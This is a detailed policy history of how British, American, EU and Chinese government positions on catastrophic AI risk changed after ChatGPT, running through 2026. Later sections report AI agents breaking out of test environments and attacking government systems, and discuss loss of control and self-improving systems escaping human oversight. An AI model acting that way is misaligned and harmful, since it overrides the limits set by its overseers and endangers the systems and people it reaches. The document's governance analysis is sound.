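# How governments changed their positions on AI risk after ChatGPT

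## Government positions before ChatGPT and the events that followed its release

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes prose and computer code, and that was free at launch. Governments already had policies on artificial intelligence, most of which dealt with discrimination, privacy, surveillance, product safety or economic competition. Very few touched on the possibility that the most capable AI models might do harm on a very large scale. In the two years after the release, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China each took up that possibility in official texts. Some of them also founded institutes, obtained promises from companies or passed laws with it in mind.

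*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, dates concern in Britain about catastrophic risks to around 2012, when companies such as DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, began to produce impressive results. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the danger at length in *Superintelligence*. But a House of Lords committee that looked into AI in 2018 considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Most officials in Washington and Brussels would probably have agreed.

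### The terms

A government's official position is what it commits itself to in published documents, institutions, spending and law, not a single politician's remarks. In 2019, for example, Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but Ritchie and colleagues find that no policy immediately followed.

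In early 2023 policy-makers usually spoke of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models are the standard example. Frontier AI, a term the British government took up later that year, is narrower. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Some writers include danger in the definition. Seekins, in *Promoting innovation, mitigating risk*, a survey of AI policy in the leading economies, defines frontier AI as models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Under that definition, nobody can say whether a model belongs to the frontier until they have settled whether it is dangerous, which is usually the point in dispute. Frontier AI also differs from artificial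 general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Analysts for the UK government later pointed out that a frontier model could be powerful or risky without being an AGI, because the risk comes from what the model can do and how people use it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, for example from a biological or cyber attack that an AI model helps someone carry out, or from loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike an attack, loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. The two call for different precautions, and a government can take one seriously while ignoring the other.

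Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. The AI Act that the EU eventually passed sets a threshold at 10^25 operations (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). Training compute is only a rough sign of capability, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

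### Britain

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, is a ten-year plan for growth with a chapter on governance. Most of that chapter is about who should regulate AI. Since 2018 ministers had held that existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and data protection, were best placed to handle AI in their own fields. They argued that harms from AI are often extensions of harms that exist without it, that a general law could never cover the detail of every use, and that existing regulators could respond faster than Parliament. The strategy reopened the question without deciding it. Ministers listed three options: removing some rules, keeping the sector-by-sector approach, and adding principles that apply to all sectors. They promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in early 2022.

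A short section near the end of the chapter covers long-term risk. In its first sentence, the government commits to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a generally capable AI whose aims do not match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The next sentences return to present dangers such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Two of the chapter's ten listed actions follow from this section. The Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across government, including whether the civil service had the technical expertise for it. The government would also work with national security, defence and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The White House's Blueprint and the Commission's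 AI Act proposal, the main American and European texts of those years, contain nothing comparable.

The tone had changed ten months later, when ministers presented the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) to Parliament on 18 July 2022. The paper set out how the sector-by-sector approach would work. The department would ask regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI", and it would regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Unlike the European Commission, it declined to write a single legal definition of AI. It instead described AI systems by two characteristics: they learn from data in ways that are hard to explain, and they act with some autonomy, so responsibility for what they do can be unclear.

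Officials knew about large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They named three in a footnote, including OpenAI's GPT-3. In a table of examples, they listed the regulatory problems such models raise: leaks of private information from training data, harmful or inappropriate output, and the reproduction of bias. They also considered a start-up that builds a customer-service product on a language model and wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Under the proposed framework, the firm would look to the regulators of those fields for the rules.

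The case shows the framework's greatest weakness, which was that no regulator was responsible for the model itself. The department defended its approach partly by arguing that new risks were unlikely to develop consistently across the whole economy. That assumption is reasonable for separate products but poor for a single model on which thousands of firms build, because a flaw in the model then appears in every sector at once.

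### The United States

Two offices of the Biden administration acted within three days of each other in October 2022, on matters that had almost nothing in common.

On 4 October Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, presented the work of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. After a year of consultation they offered five protections:

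- safe and effective systems
- no discrimination by algorithms
- privacy of data
- notice that an automated system is in use, with an explanation of what it decides
- a human alternative for those who want to opt out

They had in mind harms that had already happened to particular people. Police had wrongly arrested fathers based on facial recognition, a video surveillance system had flagged a student for cheating, and software built on the assumption that Black patients were at lower risk of kidney disease had kept them from getting transplants.

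The full text of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* has a scope that follows from those cases. It covers any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. One passage anticipates the later debate on frontier models by stating that developers should test systems before release and that one possible outcome should be a decision not to release. But the tests are meant to establish whether a system is safe for its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

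The Blueprint is also weak evidence of an official position. Legal notices on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* page describe the Blueprint as non-binding and say it "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

The other measure had the full force of law. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given notice of the thinking behind it three weeks earlier. In the past, Sullivan explained in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced chips that was no longer enough, and the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department put this into practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements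 New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of that day, sets out the main restrictions on China:

- Exporters need a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips, or computers that contain them.
- They need one for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, including some goods made outside the United States.
- They need one to supply Chinese factories that make logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable limits. The bureau presumes that it will refuse when the factory has a Chinese owner.
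- American citizens and companies need one to support such factories at all.

All of this was in force by 21 October, before the public had finished commenting on it.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its citizens with AI surveillance tools. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for these purposes. Its concerns included very large harms, even nuclear war, but they were about a rival state with powerful computers. Nothing in its stated reasons suggests that an AI model might be dangerous in American hands or outside anyone's control. By restricting access to chips, the rule also limited the compute available for training models, but only for developers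 in China. An American company could train a model of any size without telling the government.

### The European Union

The EU had gone furthest towards a general law. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. This draft of what became the AI Act sorts "specific uses of AI" into four levels of risk, and Seekins gives an example for each of the top three. The law would ban social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour, as an unacceptable risk. Recruitment software is high-risk, so its maker would have to meet a list of requirements and pass an assessment before selling it. A chatbot falls in the level below, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Uses in the lowest level would face no new rules.

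The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal lists substantial requirements for high-risk systems: good-quality data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For other systems, the Commission wanted to impose as little as possible, and it confined legal intervention to situations that already caused concern or could be expected to in the near future. This limited approach also fit the proposal's legal basis. The Commission's primary stated aim was a working single market, which it feared 27 different national AI laws would break up. It modelled the draft on EU product safety law, under which a maker declares what a product is for and has duties that depend on that purpose.

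A language model fits this scheme badly. The same model could draft a job advertisement and rank the applicants, but only ranking the applicants would have been a high-risk use. The model's developer would have had few duties or none, because it had declared no purpose for the model. Some people in Brussels had seen this problem well before ChatGPT. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise draft dated 29 November 2021, already had a provision on general-purpose AI. In November 2022 the proposal was still not law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to agree on a text.

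### China

Only China had binding national rules for particular kinds of AI service. According to Seekins, its regulators address one problem at a time, an incremental approach that suits a country able to pass and amend rules quickly. China puts political and social stability ahead of individual rights, and it also aims to lead the world in AI. The rules are less top-down than they look from outside. According to Chun and colleagues, academics, companies, think tanks and mid-level officials all help develop them.

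China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news items or goods a person sees, took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and three other bodies required companies to let users switch off personal recommendations. They also forbade companies to use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices, and gave delivery workers some protection from the algorithms that set their routes and hours. Companies also had to promote "mainstream" values. Any company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to register it with the state.

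On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023. The rules require providers to label synthetic content that could mislead people, verify users' identities, and make sure that anyone whose face or voice a user edits has consented. Chun et al. and Seekins both present the rules as a response to deepfakes, which were the main concern. But the definition of deep synthesis also covers software that generates text and holds question-and-answer dialogues, so a Chinese ChatGPT would have been regulated from launch, which was true in no other country.

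On risks from the technology itself, a government expert committee had published a code of AI ethics in 2021 under which AI should always remain under human control. The code was a statement of principle, like the British passage on AGI, while the binding rules dealt with content, consumers and public order.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days, according to TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023), and 100 million within two months, according to a figure Seekins cites. OpenAI had been selling developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, and the model behind ChatGPT was a refinement of it. But now a minister, a journalist or a schoolchild could try the technology by typing a question.

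On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessor. It scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, where the earlier model had scored in about the bottom tenth. OpenAI published a technical report but withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, and no government had the power to demand that information on safety grounds.

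Within days, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check.

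The signatories also made requests of policy-makers, which received less attention than the pause. They wanted regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content, a system of audits and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for AI safety research. The concerns they gave in the letter included propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control of civilisation.

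More than a thousand people had signed the letter when the press reported on it at the end of March, and the number later passed 30,000. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning (the method behind modern AI); Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI. The heads of the companies that would have had to pause did not sign.

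Geoffrey Hinton had not signed either. Hinton is the British-born researcher whose team at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that, according to Ritchie and colleagues, alerted researchers around the world to the promise of deep learning. On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In the near term, he feared a flood of false images and text, and upheaval in the job market. In the longer term, he feared machines more intelligent than people. He had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. After his resignation, it was much harder to describe the concern as one that only outsiders held.

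The last of these events came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, though none of the three had signed the pause letter.

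The wording explains the difference in signatories. The pause letter has a deadline, a threshold and an instruction to named kinds of company, while the extinction statement has none of these. Someone who wanted a moratorium could sign the statement, and so could someone who was training the next model and wanted light regulation. Both could say afterwards that governments had followed their advice. The dates alone don't show whether either text influenced governments.

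### Four levels of change

Governments' responses to these events are hard to compare. A summit declaration and a law with fines are both changes of position, but the law is a stronger commitment. Sorting the responses into four levels makes the comparison easier.

| Level | What counts as a change |
|---|---|
| Words | The government recognises a risk in a strategy, white paper or declaration |
| Institutions and money | It sets up a body, hires staff or commits funds to deal with the risk |
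| Voluntary commitments | Companies make public promises to the government, with no legal penalty of their own |
| Binding law | Companies or others must comply, and the state can punish them if they do not |

An AI safety institute, for instance, is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It usually has no power to regulate, so it belongs at the level of institutions and money, however good its tests are. The levels reflect how much force a measure has while it is in effect, not how long it lasts.

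Britain's record before ChatGPT shows that a government can change its stated position without making a matching change to its institutions or laws. In September 2021, the government said in a published strategy that it took the risk from non-aligned AGI seriously. No major government had put a stronger statement in writing. But the passage came with no budget and no new body, only a task for an existing office. In July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed six principles for regulation, on subjects such as safety, fairness and redress, but chose not to put them into law. Regulators would interpret them, preferably through guidance or voluntary measures, and the principles would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations".

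The two documents can be defended only partly as a division of labour in which the centre of government watched the long term and regulators handled the present. The regulators held the legal powers, but they were instructed to leave hypothetical risks aside, and in 2022 nearly everyone in government would have called the risk from AGI hypothetical.

Governments can make binding rules without first issuing statements. The American chip controls were binding law from their first day, and the government's stated reasons for them did not include danger from AI models themselves.

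## Britain: from the March 2023 white paper to an AI bill that never came

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release and one week after the pause letter, the British government published the white paper that ministers had promised for early 2022. It came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created that February. Over the next eleven months the department went from calling rules for foundation models premature to making a case for them, but no British government has introduced an AI bill since.

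### The white paper

In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), officials kept most of the plan of July 2022. They cut its six principles to five:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- people should be able to learn when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions
- systems should treat people fairly
- somebody should be clearly responsible for each system
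- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, with no new law at first and no AI regulator. Ministers put off even a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. They expected to introduce it later, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop it if regulators applied the principles well enough without it.

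The department argued that people who distrust AI will not use it and the country then misses the benefits, so some regulation would help growth, but too much would hinder it. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, warned in the foreword that legislating too early would burden businesses, and presented Britain's exit from the European Union as the freedom to choose its own approach. Companies, however, had complained that without rules that cut across sectors, they faced a patchwork of laws and could not tell which applied to them. Shared principles without legal force were meant to address both concerns.

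Many of the people consulted on the 2022 plan wanted more than the limited coordination between regulators that the department had proposed. In response, it promised central functions inside government to assess AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones and check whether the framework was working. Without them, nobody would have been responsible for noticing risks in the gaps between regulators' remits.

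The white paper gave foundation models more attention than the 2022 plan had, but the department again concluded that rules should depend on how a model is used. Donelan pointed out that a chatbot that summarises a long article presents very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. The example is fair, but the white paper left a gap in the 2022 plan unfilled, because no regulator had the job of checking a model's capabilities before release, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

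In the white paper's section on such models, officials judged that specific rules would be premature because the technology was changing so quickly. They raised the possibility of monitoring training compute, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The 2021 strategy had included a separate commitment on existential risk from AGI, but the white paper mentioned it only as an example of an unlikely but very damaging risk for the central team to watch.

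### From sovereign capability to safety

Less than four weeks later, on 24 April 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The main justification was sovereign capability, meaning that Britain should be able to build and run its own foundation models and not depend wholly on foreign suppliers. Ministers based the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and wanted its first pilots to be in public services. The announcement mentioned safety, but as a quality that British models should have. The taskforce fitted the spending plans in the white paper, where Donelan had listed £900 million for a national AI research computer and a supercomputer able to run large models.

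The taskforce's purpose changed over the summer. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, and the extinction statement followed within a week. On 12 June he told London Tech Week that Britain should be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, and announced that the three companies would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Six days later the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in a Financial Times essay in April that the race to "God-like AI" had to slow down. Ministers now described the taskforce's first job as safety research ahead of an international summit in the autumn.

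By 7 September, when Hogarth published a first progress report, the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that spring's open letters, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce was hiring researchers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

Within five months, the government was using money first announced for building British models to test American ones. The change could happen so fast because it needed no Act of Parliament or new budget, only a chair with strong views, a prime minister who shared enough of them and a new name. A later government could have turned the taskforce to another purpose just as easily.

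In the last week of October the government published *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the summit. Officials grouped the dangers into harms to society, deliberate misuse and loss of control. In an annex on the years to 2030, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, found too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence from a highly capable and poorly controlled future system, but noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. Officials described the longer study of future scenarios that followed as outside government policy, so it is weak evidence of an official position. The discussion paper is better evidence, since Donelan later presented it as the first formal assessment by any government of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

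Prime Minister Sunak warned in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the extinction statement but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet. Fifteen months earlier, his party had asked regulators to leave hypothetical risks aside.

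The policy Sunak set out in the speech was much milder than his warning. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it believed in innovation as a matter of principle and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He instead announced a permanent institute to take over the taskforce's work, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But the institute had no right to demand access, so it would see only what the companies chose to show it.

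### What had changed by February 2024

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded to the white paper's consultation in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The response keeps the white paper's title and framework but differs from it on several points.

| Point | March 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles, applied by existing regulators | Proposed | Kept |
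| What rules should apply to | The use of AI, not the technology | The use of AI, and in future perhaps the developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Foundation models | Specific rules would be premature | They strain a framework based on use, and there is a case for binding requirements |
| Legislation | None at first, then possibly a duty on regulators | Every country will need some in the end, but no date for Britain |
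| Main reason for waiting | Burdens on business and lost flexibility | The government does not yet understand the risks well enough |
| Central functions | Proposed | Under construction, with a new team to assess risks across sectors |
| Risks in the foreground | Health, privacy, bias, human rights | Those, together with misuse, autonomous systems, biosecurity and alignment |

The most important change concerns the companies that build the models. In 2023 the department had wanted to regulate how AI was used, which left developers such as OpenAI with few duties of their own. This was the main objection to its framework, and the department now in effect accepted it. It made what it called a pro-innovation case for "targeted binding requirements" on the small number of organisations that build highly capable general-purpose systems, so that somebody would be accountable for making them safe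 enough. Regulators would still deal with uses.

The government's reason for waiting had also changed, from avoiding burdens on business to needing to understand the risks. The new reason, unlike the old one, implied that the wait would eventually end, and the department wrote that legislation would follow "once understanding of risk has matured". But it did not say how maturity would be judged or who would judge it. It concluded that the government would legislate once it was "confident that it is the right thing to do", a condition so open that no critic could ever show ministers had broken their promise.

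Donelan, the secretary of state, wrote in support of the policy that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all backed it. Their backing is poor evidence that the policy was adequate, since it required very little of them. It does show that ministers still had the companies' cooperation, which the testing depended on.

### The critics and the government's replies

Some critics argued that the regulators Britain had asked to oversee AI were unable to do so. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, pointed out that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator with full responsibility for them. A rejected job applicant who suspected that software had discriminated against them might have a case under equality law, but no single regulator supervised the software. Existing regulators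 had little technical expertise, and the white paper gave them no new powers.

In response, the department announced £10 million in February 2024 to build up regulators' AI skills. It also published guidance on applying the principles and asked a number of regulators to explain their approach to AI by 30 April. That May, the House of Commons committee that oversaw the department found the £10 million clearly insufficient; split evenly among ten regulators, it would be £1 million each. The measures also did not address the other half of the criticism, because even a better-trained regulator cannot act where it has no legal authority.

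The same committee had already complained that Britain had no law to support its diplomacy. In August 2023 it asked for a short, tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, the annual statement of the laws a government plans to pass. It warned that without one, everyone could end up following EU or US standards, whatever Britain said at its summit. The speech contained no such bill.

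Ministers answered that voluntary measures were right for now because they could keep pace with the technology. They had a point, since the European Commission's 2021 draft law had already proved a poor fit for general-purpose models. But the argument works best against detailed rules on how to build a safe model. A short law that gave the government access to models before release and required companies to report serious incidents would not have needed a mature understanding of the risks, and would have helped officials develop one.

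### Labour's promise

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Donelan's department had argued for something close to this five months earlier, but with conditions that Labour left out.

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, Keir Starmer's new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and the list of bills for the session did not include one on AI. In November, Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said that a law would come the following year. He said it would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the government's testing institute independence from ministers.

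In 2025 ministers focused largely on growth. In January Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for the government and which deals mostly with data centres, computing power and the use of AI in public services. In February the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The promised bill slipped, and the plans for a safety law lapsed while Starmer was still prime minister. In September 2026 a consultant's note for businesses, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026), reported that the government had said since 2024 that it meant to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill.

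The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view of the government's priorities in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. It found that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth but had also taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The committee called the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators each dealing with some harms and nobody coordinating them. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made much the same argument three years earlier. The committee also objected that powerful developers could pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. It wanted a dedicated AI law and, as Heaton reported, a single independent regulator to enforce it.

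### A new prime minister and a new argument against a bill

By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written both the white paper and the response. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the culture department regained the word "digital" in its title. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gained a seat in the cabinet and issued the main AI statements of the autumn through the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The change can be read as lowering the status of technology policy or as raising that of AI. Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026), a commentary for the news site Zeteo, describes Burnham as a late convert who, by his own account, had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all.

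Pressure for a law grew quickly that September. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, traced it partly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Breese also attributed it to reports that AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) from American laboratories had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Some campaigners wanted a law against superintelligence, AI that could surpass people and escape their control.

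Narayan, the minister, replied at the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers whom Breese quotes disputed the legal part of this. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the position. Training a model on copyrighted work without a licence may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. A developer with licensed material may train any model it likes. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest case the British courts have heard, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because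 it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The argument is even weaker as safety policy. Copyright law protects authors and photographers, and whether a developer has paid for its data does not affect how dangerous its model is. Even a perfect ban on training in Britain would not protect people there from a model trained in California, and the agents that worried Parliament were foreign.

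### The measures of October 2026

Narayan made a more serious case on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The minister recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but that these had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan called this a modest beginning, too small for the task, but concluded from it that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws. The example is awkward for a government without an AI law, because the inspectors of 1833 had an Act of Parliament behind them and could enter a mill without the owner's consent. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred specialists but no equivalent power.

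On legislation, the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Donelan's formula of February 2024 had been much the same.

The practical measures were in a statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026):

- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 of them in 18 departments.
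- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to cover cyber attacks by AI and loss of control.
- Britain would explore hardware that lets outsiders verify a developer's claims about its systems.
- An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance would report directly to the prime minister. As Sir Patrick Vallance, its chair had written the 2023 review of regulation on which the white paper drew.

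The third measure matters most for the government's official position, because ministers were now proposing to deal with loss of control through a law. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they would look at how operators could report near misses as well as serious incidents. But the bill exists to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and rules of this kind mainly govern organisations that an AI system might harm, not frontier developers. Narayan asked the developers themselves not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

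The government soon went further, if one report is right. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an UnHerd article, described a new clause that ministers had added to their proposals for the cyber bill in mid-October. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. As described, this would be the closest any British government has come to binding powers over frontier developers, though inside a cyber-security bill and with little publicity. The Prime Minister's Office summarised the bill at the end of November, listing tougher rules for essential services, coverage of data centres and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but did not mention powers over AI companies.

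Britain's voluntary access to new models also proved fragile in October. The Straits Times, relaying a Telegraph report, said in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that President Trump's administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had then withdrawn the request. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access", and that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

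Growth remained part of the programme. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, set out a single package of help for British AI companies and protection from AI threats.

### The committee's ten gaps

The most detailed criticism of British policy came on 18 November from the MPs who oversee the new business and science department. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they started where the white paper had started in 2023, with the argument that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it. The department had concluded from this that law could wait. The committee concluded that it could not, because agents had since broken out of test environments and got into government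 systems. It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and identified ten gaps:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies what companies claim about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release.
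5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress, and the rules on liability are inadequate too.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

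The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Chinese companies are releasing more and more of these models, and no authority can recall them once copies have spread. The fourth gap reflects a worry that hardly came up in the 2023 debates, that a company may use a very capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. A law that applies only at release would not cover that period.

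The October measures partly addressed some of these gaps. Ministers were considering incident reporting and verification, and the institute had regained its access to new models. But the government still relied on companies' goodwill for most of them. The committee stressed that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If the institute told a minister that a model was dangerous, the minister could call the company but had no power to stop it.

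The committee thought one law would not be enough. It recommended targeted legislation against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. This plan is much larger than the one Labour promised in 2024, which may have given some ministers a reason to put off the whole subject. But the targeted legislation could be passed as a short bill of the kind MPs had asked for in August 2023.

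### Whether a bill has followed

No minister had announced an AI bill by 7 December 2026. When the government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, it emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers had given the same answer in 2018, in 2022 and in the white paper.

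Ten days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, and gave the strongest warning yet from a British prime minister. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham described a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build and improve their successors without human control. Burnham wanted governments to agree on four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had already put another £500 million into cyber defences and frontier model testing.

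The second and third guardrails closely match gaps that the Commons committee had found in British law. Burnham proposed to address them first through an international agreement, using Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Asked about a domestic AI bill, the prime minister offered no timetable and indicated, according to Business Quarter, that international principles should come before further national legislation. Khan objected that "Principles are not laws". The target for the compact is the G20 summit of November 2027, although Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start earlier.

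Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest defence of this order of events the following weekend. He argued that the country could not simply pass a law and expect the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). He also claimed in a BBC interview that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

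This is a better argument than the one about copyright. The Commons committee accepted that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Faced with a burdensome law, some of those companies might leave the British market, and the institute would lose its early access to their models. That risk must depend on what the law requires. Few companies would give up a market of nearly 70 million people to avoid reporting incidents, but they might hesitate to stay if the law included a power to halt releases.

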